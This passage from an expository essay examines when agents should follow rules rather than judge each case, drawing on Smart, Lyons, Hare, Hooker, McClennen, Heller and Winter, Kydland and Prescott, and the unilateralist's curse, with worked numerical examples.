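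Both men later changed their minds in part. According to Bateman's *G. E. Moore and J. M. Keynes*, Moore reversed his view in his *Ethics* (1912), holding that individuals are always justified in judging a case for themselves, and Keynes played a part in the change. In a 1938 essay about his youth, quoted at length in *My Early Beliefs* (Wittgenstein's Logic of Language), Keynes recalled that he and his friends had claimed the wisdom and self-control to judge every case on its merits. He now thought this claim rested on a disastrously mistaken view of how reasonable people are, and that he and his friends had failed to see how far civilisation depends on rules and conventions. Yet he still called himself an "immoralist", someone who recognises no obligation to obey general rules.

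### Smart's charge of rule worship

J. J. C. Smart thought that such a duty would be irrational. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he accepts that a person who is in a hurry or may be biased should follow a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. But he calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule when someone has had time to work out the consequences, is certain of being impartial, and knows that breaking it this time would be better and would prevent avoidable misery.

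Smart asks why it should matter that an act belongs to a class of acts that usually turn out well. One might as well pick a man to play cricket for Australia because all his brothers have. The brothers' success is some evidence that he is good, but it hardly matters to selectors who have watched him bat for years.

He later made the same charge, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, against some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results. A deontologist can answer that her reason for obeying never depended on results, but someone who follows a rule only because she predicts badly can't give that answer.

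Smart borrows an illustration from John Stuart Mill, who compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, the tables sailors use to work out their position. Smart imagines an almanac that gives the right position in 99% of cases, and a long calculation from the original observations that is right in every case. He says a sailor who had done the calculation would be foolish to trust the almanac instead, but should stick to the almanac if she is likely enough to have made a mistake.

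### A navigator who disagrees with the almanac

We can work out how likely is enough. Suppose that a navigator's calculations are right 95% of the time, that her slips are unrelated to the almanac's errors, and that all wrong positions are equally dangerous. Over 10,000 calculations, the following happens:

- The almanac is wrong 100 times. She gets the right position in 95 of these cases and makes a slip in the other five.
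- The almanac is right 9,900 times. She makes a slip in 495 of these cases.

Her result therefore differs from the almanac's 595 times. She is right in 95 of these cases, or 16%, and the almanac is right in 495, or 83%. In the remaining five, both are wrong. She should use the almanac each time, even though her working looks correct to her. Obeying the rule is the best choice by her own estimate of her errors, so she doesn't need to worship the rule to follow it. She should trust her calculation over the almanac only if more than 99% of her calculations are right.

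Now suppose that she calculates her position twice, from separate observations, and gets the same result both times, but it differs from the almanac's. Two slips will seldom produce the same wrong answer, so let us say they do so in 1% of the cases where she slips twice. She would then correctly contradict the almanac about 90 times in 10,000 double calculations, and wrongly contradict it with two matching results about once in 40,000. When the two calculations agree against the almanac, they are right 99.7% of the time.

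She is no better at calculating than before, but she has recognised an exception. Her general unreliability is no longer a reason to obey the rule, because she already allowed for it in reaching the 99.7%. If she used the almanac now, she would probably steer by a position she had good reason to think wrong.

A second calculation, like any check on one's own reasoning, is useful only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the ship's clock is wrong on one day in forty and throws both calculations off by the same amount, while her overall accuracy is still 95%. When the two results agree with each other but not with the almanac, they are right only 27% of the time, so she should go back to obeying the rule. Before she trusts two matching results, she has to ask whether the same problem could have affected both. Similarly, if someone wants to break a promise, a friend's approval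 means little when the friend has heard only that person's side of the story.

### Whether the best rule prescribes the same acts as maximising

A rule could simply include its exceptions. In 1965 the philosopher David Lyons argued, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism*, that this would leave some kinds of rule utilitarianism with nothing distinctive to prescribe. His collapse argument runs roughly as follows:

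1. Suppose a rule gives the best results except in circumstances C.
2. The rule "do the same, except in C" gives equally good results elsewhere and better results in C. It is therefore a better rule.
3. The same reasoning applies to every other kind of exception.
4. The best rule therefore includes all justified exceptions, and it prescribes the same acts as choosing the best act in each case.

Smart had ended his article with a shorter version. Some rule utilitarians allowed people to judge a case by its results when two rules conflict. But if "do whatever has the best results" is one of the rules, it conflicts with any other rule whenever obeying that other rule would not be best, so people would always end up judging by results. Given both objections, rule utilitarians must choose between rules that omit some justified exceptions, and so require acts with worse results, and rules that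 include them all, and so amount to maximising.

The collapse argument assesses a rule by what would happen if people did exactly what it prescribes. The navigator shows why this matters:

| Rule | Right position if she never erred | Right position at her actual skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the almanac | 99% | 99% |
| Use the almanac except when it is wrong | 100% | 95% |
| Use the almanac except when two separate calculations agree against it | 100% | 99.9% |

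The second rule, like maximising, prescribes the right position every time. But she can find out when the almanac is wrong only by calculating, so if she tried to follow the rule, she would always rely on her own result. Lyons did not extend his equivalence to theories that judge a rule by the effects of people accepting it, including their mistakes in applying it.

Part of the argument still holds, because the third rule is better than the first. An agent should add to its rule the exceptions it can reliably recognise, if recognising them is worth the time and effort. It should leave out the others, even though some of them are real. Hooker also points out that long and complicated rules take more effort to teach and learn, so even a moral code written for careful people should leave out many justified exceptions.

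### The gap between rule-maker and subject

Someone who makes a rule for others often can't tell who is able to recognise exceptions. Suppose an owner has 100 ships. Ten of the captains calculate their position correctly 99.9% of the time, and the other ninety do so 95% of the time, but the owner doesn't know which captains are which. If they all rely on their own calculations, they will be right about 95.5% of the time on average, compared with 99% if they all use the almanac. The owner therefore has good reason to order everyone to use the almanac without exception.

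One of the ten excellent captains knows from her record that when she disagrees with the almanac, her calculation is right 91% of the time. She has good reason to follow it, and the owner might agree if he knew her record. But he can't allow exceptions for captains who feel sure of themselves, because the other ninety may feel just as sure.

A lawmaker can be right to want everyone to obey a rule in every case, while each citizen is right to see reasons for breaking it in some cases. The legal philosophers Frederick Schauer and Larry Alexander called this the *asymmetry of authority* and *the gap*, respectively. Neither the lawmaker nor the citizen is making a mistake, so better reasoning by either would not close the gap. Alexander and Emily Sherwin later argued that lawmakers therefore benefit if people believe rules are more binding than they are.

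Punishment can give the captain a reason to obey. Moore noted that a likely punishment is one of an act's bad results, so it can make the act wrong even if nothing else does. If the owner dismisses every captain who departs from the almanac, even the best ones may decide to use it. But then the owner, like the captain, must decide whether to make an exception to a rule. If she disobeyed and saved the ship, dismissing her would lose him an excellent captain, and he would gain only by deterring the others.

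Kliemt (1987), in *The Reason of Rules and the Rule of Reason*, argues that economists can explain why rational people would want to live under rules, but that those people wouldn't necessarily obey the rules or take the trouble to enforce them. Each would prefer to leave the enforcing to somebody else.

Kliemt also explains how the gap can arise within one person. In standard economic theory, a rational agent has full control over each choice at the time she makes it. Her present self can change what her later selves will gain or lose, but it can't choose for them, so she resembles a team of people who take turns making decisions. Unlike a computer program, whose later branches can all be fixed in advance, she can only take the next step and predict what she will want after that. If the navigator resolves in port always to use the almanac, her resolution alone gives her no reason to use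 it at sea when two separate calculations agree with each other and contradict it.

### Hare's trained dispositions

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed one way to keep people following a rule in such cases. He divided moral thought into two levels. At the critical level, people assess principles by their results, preferably at leisure and with good information. At the intuitive level, they apply the principles they have acquired from their upbringing or earlier reflection. Hare argued that ordinary people need a firm disposition to follow these principles and should feel bad about breaking them, although an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias would need only the critical level.

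Suppose a person makes 1,000 promises and can recognise five as real exceptions, where breaking the promise would gain 20. If she is flexible enough to break those five, she will also be tempted into 40 bad breaches that lose 5 each. She gains 100 and loses 200, so she would do better if her character never let her break a promise. Hooker gives a more extreme comparison, in which a decision procedure that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly worse than the best, may well be better than one that leads to 990 best acts and ten disasters.

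This is a good argument for having the disposition, but it doesn't show that every act resulting from the disposition is right. Smart imagines that he has promised a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. He is fairly sure that he would keep the promise, because he is in the habit of keeping promises and telling the truth, but he thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital.

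Hare's theory can therefore explain why a good person keeps the promise, and why we shouldn't blame him much. But if we judge acts by their results, keeping it is still worse. Hooker finds it paradoxical to condemn an act chosen by the procedure the theory recommends. This seems less strange given that the best available habit can still produce some bad results, just as the best drug can harm some patients. But if a person could make this one exception without weakening her habit, Hare's argument would give her no reason to keep the promise.

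### Hooker's rule-consequentialism

Hooker avoids this conflict by judging single acts by rules. On his view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if it were widely internalised. People internalise a rule when it shapes their motives as well as their beliefs. The rules then determine which acts are right, as well as helping people choose.

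In one of Hooker's examples, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and the truth will annoy her and cause tension between you. Suppose you can quickly calculate the expected values and they favour lying. According to Hooker, lying would still be wrong, because the best code forbids lies except where they are needed to prevent a disaster.

Critics object that a theory concerned with good results contradicts itself if it requires acts with worse ones. Hooker answers that he defends the theory as the impartial principle that best fits our convictions about right and wrong, after we have reflected on both the principle and the convictions. His argument doesn't start from a commitment to producing the most good. He would also break a minor promise to prevent someone's death, because his code includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. That rule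 doesn't apply when breaking the promise would produce only a slightly better result.

Someone who accepts this standard has a reason to obey the rule even when she knows for certain that the case is an exception, because breaking the rule would be wrong. That reason doesn't depend on how badly she predicts. Predicting badly does not by itself give someone who still judges acts by their true expected value a reason to accept the standard.

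The disaster rule also makes obedience depend on prediction again, because a person has to judge whether the threat of disaster is real. She will have seen few cases that could help her correct her judgement, as with the enormous gains that Chappell's agent may calculate.

### McClennen's resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the American philosopher Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one adopted it, even if another act would look better to someone considering only the present. He called this *resolute choice*.

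Suppose that on Sunday evening an investor judges that selling her shares the next day would lose her 5 on average. She also knows that the morning news will frighten her into wanting to sell. There are three ways she might deal with this:

- If she is *myopic*, she plans not to sell, without considering what she will want in the morning, and then sells. She loses 5.
- If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she will sell and pays her broker 2 to lock her account. She loses 2.
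- If she is *resolute*, she decides not to sell and keeps to her decision. She loses nothing.

The resolute investor does best if she can keep to her plan. Kliemt's rational chooser couldn't keep to it just by resolving to, because on Monday she would choose whatever looked best then. McClennen thought this was a flaw in the usual account of rationality, since an agent who can cooperate with her earlier self does better by her own standards than one who can't. Real people do sometimes keep resolutions without locks or penalties, though less often than they would like.

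However, her plan protects her from a fear that she had reason to distrust in advance. Suppose an urgent hospital bill arrives on Monday, and she can pay it only by selling. Her reasons for the plan don't apply to this case, and she would have made an exception on Sunday if she had thought of it. Resolute choice allows people to revise their plans when they learn something they had not foreseen. Similarly, a navigator choosing a policy in port should choose the one under which two separate calculations take precedence over the almanac, and being resolute would then mean following the calculations.

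Resolute choice supports obeying a rule in a recognised exception only if the agent gained something earlier by being certain to obey even then. The navigator gains nothing by being certain to follow the almanac, because it gives the right position just as often whether or not he always follows it. But the friend on the desert island may have entrusted his fortune to Smart only because he was sure the jockey club would get it. If he had expected Smart to reconsider, he might have refused, and there would have been no money for the hospital either.

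## Rule-following as an equilibrium between agents

The friend on the desert island decides what to do with his fortune by predicting what Smart would do with it. When other people base their choices on predictions of what an agent will do, the agent's rule can change their behaviour as well as the agent's. Whether the rule is worth keeping then depends partly on which rules the other people keep.

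Game theorists call a set of strategies, one for each player, a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only her own. A rule is stable in this sense if nobody gains by dropping it while everyone else follows it. Driving on the left is stable in Britain because anyone who switched alone would soon crash. An equilibrium is *weak* if some player could switch alone without losing anything.

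### Act rationality and rule rationality

In *Rule Rationality*, Aumann (2017) distinguished two ways of being rational. An act-rational agent chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational agent follows a rule for each kind of situation that does best on the whole, though not necessarily every time. Aumann thinks that people seldom choose such rules deliberately. He thinks they acquire them through evolution and learning, and often follow them by acting on their emotions.

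Aumann's main example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $100 with a stranger, who can accept or reject the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. They never meet, and they play only once. A responder who is offered $20 would do best to take it, but most people in experiments reject such offers. Aumann argues that they follow a rule, enforced by pride and anger, against letting others humiliate them. The rule is useful in ordinary life, where people who accept any treatment can expect to be treated badly, and people still feel pride in a laboratory.

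This explains why people might follow the rule when they can't tell the two settings apart, but not why someone who can tell them apart should follow it in both. A possible reason is that other people can see whether she makes the distinction.

### Two games treated as one

Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, a paper with the same title as Aumann's lecture, built a model of this reason. Two players face a set of possible games, each with a known probability, and they choose in two stages:

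1. Each player sorts the games into groups. She must later act the same way in all the games of a group.
2. Each player sees how the other has grouped the games. Chance then picks a game, each player learns which of her own groups it belongs to, and both choose an act.

A player who puts two games in one group may know that they differ. She may think the difference irrelevant, or she may follow a moral principle that requires her to ignore it. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing her grouping or her acts, including the acts she would choose after an unexpected grouping. Heller and Winter expect successful habits to spread by imitation until nobody can do better with another, without supposing that people work out the equilibrium themselves.

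In their first example, chance picks one of two games with equal probability, and in both games each player either cooperates or defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, which takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, cooperating is better if the other player cooperates too. A player's payoffs are as follows:

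| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Players who treat each game separately will both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1 each. They each get at most 9 in the Stag Hunt, so they average at most 5. If both players treat the games alike and cooperate, they average 9.

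The last column shows a weakness in this result. Against a cooperator, a player who has grouped the games also averages 9 by defecting in both, so cooperation is only weakly best within the grouping. If there is even a 1% chance that the other player will defect, she averages 8.92 by defecting and 8.91 by cooperating. Cooperation is more robust if the Stag Hunt is more common. If chance picks it 60% of the time, defecting against a cooperator averages only 8.9, and a player should cooperate as long as she is at least 91% sure that the other will.

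A player might also want to separate the games so that she could defect in one and cooperate in the other. The threat of punishment deters her, because when the other player sees that she has separated them, he defects in both, and she averages 1 instead of 9. The threat is credible because carrying it out is in his interest. He knows that she will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so even if she kept cooperating in the Stag Hunt, he would average 4.75 by defecting and only 4.5 by cooperating.

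The Stag Hunt is essential to this arrangement. If every game were the same Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would always defect in equilibrium, no matter how visibly they committed to treating all the games alike. A grouping constrains a player only if it mixes games where she would like to defect with games where she wouldn't.

### How much the other player has to see

Suppose that each player notices a change in the other's grouping only with probability q. A player who secretly separates the games gains 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the other player doesn't notice, or 0.25 on average. If he does notice, he defects in both games. She then gets 1 instead of 9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 instead of 9 in the Stag Hunt, where she cooperates because she doesn't know that he has found out. Her average loss is 8.5. Separating the games therefore doesn't benefit her if

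0.25 × (1 − q) ≤ 8.5 × q,

which means that q must be at least 1/35, or about 3%. Even poor detection can support the rule when cooperation is this valuable.

Heller and Winter report that only act-rational equilibria remain if the players can't observe each other's groupings at all. If a player's grouping made her act against her interest in some game, she could improve her result by treating that game separately, because the other players wouldn't see the change and so wouldn't respond to it.

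Another of their examples doesn't have the weakness of the first. We can picture it as a mechanic and a customer. There are two kinds of job, equally common, and a different way of cheating works for each. If the customer trusts the mechanic, the mechanic gets 9 for honest work, 10 for the right cheat and 7 for the wrong one. A mechanic who looks for opportunities will always find the right cheat. The customer knows this and doesn't trust him, so the mechanic gets only 1. A mechanic who never looks would average 8.5 by cheating blindly, so he does better by being honest. If the customer can see that the mechanic never looks, the customer will trust him, and the mechanic gets 9.

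Here honesty is strictly the best policy once the mechanic has decided not to look. Looking in secret would gain him 1 if the customer didn't notice and lose him 8 if she did, so one chance in nine of being noticed is enough to deter him. (Heller and Winter put the figure at one in eight, but one in nine follows from their payoffs.)

Visible rules don't help in every game. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, ignoring a useful difference can't benefit a player on average, and any equilibrium that requires a player to ignore one breaks down if the other player might overlook a change. When both players agree on which outcome is best in every game, they do better by telling the games apart. If no player would gain in any of the games by committing first, treating every game separately is always an equilibrium. Grouping such games can still be better for both players,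 as with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

### Rules for agents who predict perfectly

The mechanic makes no prediction errors. He could tell which cheat would work if he looked, and his rule helps him because it changes what the customer does. The proof that maximising always looks best by the agent's own estimates assumed that other people respond only to the act, but here the customer responds to the policy behind it.

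Two tests show whether an agent's reason for following a rule is commitment or poor prediction. If the agent's predictions became perfect, the investor who sells at the wrong times would no longer need her rule, but the mechanic would still need his. Hiding the rule from everyone else would remove the mechanic's reason to follow it, but the investor should still keep hers.

The classic case of commitment comes from economic policy. Milton Friedman argued in 1948 that governments should follow fixed rules because they don't know when their policies will take effect or how strongly. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that rules would be better even for a government that knew all this and wanted only what its citizens wanted. Suppose it is best if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams. A government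 that always does what is best in the circumstances will build the dams. People can foresee this, so they build the houses. A law against building there prevents both the houses and the dams.

Their main example is inflation. In their model, inflation reduces unemployment only if it is higher than people expected. To put numbers on this, suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is as expected, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. Suppose also that society's loss is the unemployment rate plus a quarter of the square of inflation. The possible results include these:

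| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 4 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 6 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 7 |

The government does better with 2% inflation than with none, whatever people expect. People who understand this will expect 2%, so the loss in equilibrium is 6. The loss would be 5 if the government could not inflate. When it can, zero inflation is not an equilibrium, because if people expected stable prices, the government could reduce the loss to 4 by inflating.

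Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize partly for identifying it. It doesn't require a conflict of interest or bad policymakers. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households, and Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion "is not that they are stupid or evil".

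A government that merely announces stable prices will still be tempted to inflate, so the rule needs outside support. Kydland and Prescott suggested that the US Congress could legislate policy rules that took effect only after two years. They also wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, which would make the rules easier to observe in Heller and Winter's sense.

The same rule can be justified both by the need for commitment and by poor prediction. Kydland and Prescott also thought that economists understood the economy too poorly to stabilise it, and that constant growth in the money supply was safer until they had a tested theory. Better forecasts would weaken that reason for the rule but not the argument from commitment.

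### Motives that others can partly see

Laws can bind a government, but an individual may have to rely on her character. Suppose a charity is choosing a treasurer. One candidate would never take its money. Another would take it only if she were certain that she could do more good with it and that nobody would find out. Neither is likely to steal, but most boards would prefer the first, because the second might overlook a risk of discovery or correctly conclude that there was none.

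A candidate who cares only about results therefore has a reason to become the kind of person who wouldn't steal in any circumstances. Suppose that she could do 100 units of good as treasurer, and that this constraint would reduce the total to 90 by ruling out a few justified exceptions. Suppose also that the board hires candidates without the constraint half the time. Acquiring it is then worthwhile if it raises her chance of getting the job above 56%. The board needs only a moderate ability to judge character for her chance to rise that much.

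She would do even better by pretending to have the constraint, if she could do so convincingly. Heller and Winter think that a genuine principle will always be more credible than a false one. They cite an experiment in which people who watched players talk for 30 seconds before a game predicted their choices better than chance. That gives honest people some advantage, but it doesn't expose every fraud. Some commitments are easier to verify than others. A used-car dealer can easily claim that he refuses on principle to bargain, but someone who has publicly kept strict religious rules for years has given much better evidence of being bound by them.

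The constraint must also be hard to remove. If the treasurer could drop it whenever she found a good enough argument, the board would have no more reason to trust her than to trust the second candidate. This strengthens Hare's case for firm dispositions, because a disposition can be useful even if its owner recognises every exception perfectly. This argument gives her no new reason to keep the rule once she has the job and could secretly give up the disposition, but a person with a real aversion to stealing won't be looking for an opportunity to do so.

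Being predictable can also harm an agent. If everyone knows that a responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive offer, she will receive very small ones. Before adopting a visible rule, an agent has to consider how both potential exploiters and potential cooperators will respond to it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Prediction errors do more harm when several agents can each act alone. Suppose five scientists have all made the same dangerous discovery. Any of them can publish it, and the others cannot undo it. Each wants to publish only if that would be best for everyone. Publishing would in fact be harmful, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If their errors are independent, all five judge correctly with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes.

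*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. If each of N agents independently has probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This problem is the optimiser's curse with many agents judging one option instead of one agent judging many. The group does whatever its most optimistic member favours, so it is biased towards acting even if no individual is biased.

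One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought rabbits in, but hardly any were living wild there until Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The bias is smaller if the agents' errors have a common source. If all five scientists relied on the same misleading safety report, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful publication would be closer to 10% than to 41%. The bias reverses when any one agent can block a plan, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic agent then decides, and too few good plans go ahead.

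Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which says that people in such situations should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They can do this by sharing what they know, demanding a higher estimate before they act, or deferring to the group. An agent who defers need not change her mind, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". In one of their models, the plan's true value and the error in each agent's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1.

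### Deferring among equals

Suppose that half of all discoveries are better published, that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and that each scientist judges either kind correctly 90% of the time. Here is how the five do under different arrangements:

| How they decide | Harmful discovery published | Beneficial discovery withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each who favours publishing does so half the time | 23% | 5% |
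| One named scientist decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If the scientists know they are equally reliable, it isn't an equilibrium for each to act on her own estimate, as the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* explains. A scientist's choice makes a difference only if none of the others publishes. If the others follow their own estimates, this means that all four think publishing is harmful. Her favourable estimate makes the odds 9 to 1 that publishing is beneficial, but each of the other four estimates divides those odds by 9. The chance that it is beneficial is then 1 in 730, so she should not publish.

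But if they all reason this way and keep quiet whatever they think, their silence is no longer evidence. Her own estimate is then her only evidence, and she should publish. They can escape this circle if each scientist who favours publishing does so with a probability of about 50%, which makes her exactly indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. Without communication or different roles, these five can't do better on average.

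Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical agents share the same values and can't communicate, the best strategy that they can all follow is always a Nash equilibrium. If one of them could improve the result by changing her own strategy, all of them could improve it by shifting their strategies slightly toward hers, so the common strategy would not have been the best. If the best strategy involves choosing at random, the equilibrium is weak.

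A vote does much better, and deferring to it is also stable among equals. Suppose a scientist favours publishing but loses by three votes to two. She now has three unfavourable estimates and two favourable ones, all equally reliable, so she should give publishing only a 10% chance of being beneficial and has no reason to defy the vote.

There is some evidence that people reason about when their choice will matter. According to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a study of US federal auctions found that firms adjusted impressively well for the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the value of what she is buying. Experiments with juries found that individuals responded to similar considerations, though the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Firms that bid often can learn from their losses, but few people decide more than once whether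 to publish a dangerous discovery.

### When each agent trusts its own estimate

People often think their own judgement is better than average. Suppose each scientist still judges correctly 90% of the time but believes the others do so only 60% of the time. One scientist favours publishing but is outvoted four to one. By her reckoning, her own judgement multiplies the odds that publishing is beneficial by 9, and each of the others' judgements divides them by only 1.5. The resulting odds are about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that publishing is beneficial, so she publishes.

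If all five scientists think this way, a vote without enforcement changes nothing, and the risk is 41% again. Acting on one's own estimate is then an equilibrium, because each scientist would stand by her own judgement even if she knew that the other four disagreed. The rule of deferring is therefore unstable among people who overrate themselves, who need it most.

However, the same scientist is afraid of what the others might do. She estimates that the group will make the wrong decision 44% of the time if everyone acts alone, and 21% of the time if everyone obeys a majority vote. She would prefer to make the decision for the group herself, which she thinks would be wrong only 10% of the time, but the others won't agree to that. So before anyone has studied the discovery, all five have a reason to accept a binding vote. After losing the vote, each would want to break the agreement, just as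 the government wants to inflate once people expect stable prices.

The scientists' problem began as one of prediction, but because they are overconfident, it is now how to make sure everyone follows the vote. They could solve it with penalties, or by giving control of the discovery to somebody who will carry out the vote. Without these measures, a scientist who judges each act by her own estimate would break the agreement when she expected that to turn out better. McClennen's resolute agent would keep it even then, because the others signed only on the understanding that she would.

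Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case in which five nations can each start a project to cool the climate. Four agree to vote and accept the result, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding it from the vote may be fairer, and would give nations a reason to commit. But the excluded nation could still act, so the arrangement still depends on some way to restrain it.

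Voluntary restraint has sometimes held. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Because it was short and scientists could expect to resume their work, it is limited evidence that people would permanently give up a project because others outvoted them.

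### What conformity can lose

Deference can also deprive a group of information. In *Rational Groupthink* (2014), agents repeatedly receive private evidence and see what the others do, but not why. An agent dissents only if her own evidence outweighs everyone else's behaviour, so most of what the agents know never shows in their actions. With normally distributed evidence, a group of any size eventually makes more mistakes than four agents who share their evidence openly. The five scientists should report their honest estimates when they vote and defer only when they act, because someone who votes with the expected majority adds nothing to the group's knowledge.

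*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform, from social disapproval to imprisonment, and that many who acted alone, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, did a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised a similar objection, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak.

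They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also accept that the curse may have done more good than harm by offsetting an excessive respect for authority, and that where this respect is still strong, more conformity could make things worse. Removing only one of two offsetting errors can lead to worse choices, as with the agent whose two biases about promises cancelled out. Several of the examples fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same result. Schindler and the Nazi authorities, for example, disagreed because they wanted different results, not because one side had misestimated the common good.

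How much restraint an agent needs depends on what would happen after a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on even if most of her rivals would not, because later trials exist to detect such problems. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that other people think worthless, even though most new businesses fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated activities and small risks of enormous harm, where no later check is likely to catch the mistake.

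## Whether rule-following survives learning and self-modification

An agent that never breaks a rule may never find out what would happen if it did, just as trials can reveal a malaria drug's side effects only if somebody takes the drug. A rule can therefore stay in force for a long time whether it is good or bad.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described how false beliefs can last. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, every player does what is best according to her beliefs about how the others would play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. They may be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently, but as long as she doesn't, she sees nothing that contradicts them. A Nash equilibrium requires more, because each player must also be right about what she would get by changing only her own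 strategy. (The original paper gave conditions under which the two have the same outcomes, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved that theorem with a counterexample.)

If a false belief leads people to try something, the results tend to correct the belief. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) imagine a peasant whose seed yields four units of corn if he plants it. His ruler takes one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and the country is at war in half of all years. The peasant keeps 1.5 units on average, more than the one unit he would get by eating the seed, so he plants. An adviser sees from the records that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats his seed, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler learns that the adviser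 was wrong.

A false belief that stops people from trying something can last much longer. In another of their examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors because it believes nobody would invest otherwise. Now and then one country refuses, and the investors take their money to the other. The agency therefore records a welfare of 0 without a monopoly and 3.3 on average with one. If both refused, the investors would have nowhere better to go and welfare would be 4 in each country. This never happens, so the only refusals the agency sees are by one country alone, and these seem to confirm its false belief.

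An agent can escape such a belief by experimenting. Suppose that following a rule always yields 1, and that breaking it always yields either 3 or 0, but the agent doesn't know which. If it gives 3 a probability of 10%, trying once loses 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on average. If the answer turns out to be 3, the agent gains 2 on every later occasion. That is an average of 0.2 per occasion, so the trial is worthwhile if at least four more occasions will follow. If the agent gives 3 a probability of only 1%, at least 49 more must follow. An agent that expects fewer occasions, or cares little about the future, will keep the rule without testing it.

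Fudenberg and Levine used this reasoning in *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) to explain a law of Hammurabi's. A man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law discouraged false accusations only if people believed that the guilty were likelier to drown than the innocent. A threat that lightning would strike criminals wouldn't have lasted, because patient young people would have committed a few crimes to see what happened and soon stopped believing it. But an accuser can test the river only after a crime, and crimes are rare while the law works. Even a patient accuser would have so few chances to use what he learnt that a false accusation wouldn't be worth the risk. By the same reasoning, mistaken rules for rare emergencies should outlast mistaken rules for everyday life.

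People can follow some rules and still see evidence against them. The investor who has barred herself from selling can still see whether the market falls after she feels the urge to sell, but a doctor who always gives the older treatment can't see how the same patient would have done on the drug. People may also ignore evidence that they can see. *Mental Models and Learning*, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, reports an experiment in which people kept making a mistake about probabilities despite ample feedback. The results suggest that mistakes last longer when people have a wrong model of the problem, because it makes them confident in their first answers and they pay less attention to the feedback.

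### When a better explanation replaces a model

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asked which mistaken beliefs last when an agent is willing to give them up. A *model* in this theory is a set of hypotheses about how acts affect outcomes, and it is *misspecified* if it leaves out the true one. Ba's agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one model and knows of a rival. Within each model, it gives every hypothesis a probability.
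2. After each outcome, it updates these probabilities and calculates how probable each model made all the outcomes so far.
3. It switches to the rival if the rival made the outcomes more than α times as probable as its own model did, where α is a fixed number above 1. It switches back if this ratio falls below 1/α.
4. It picks the act that looks best under the model it is using.

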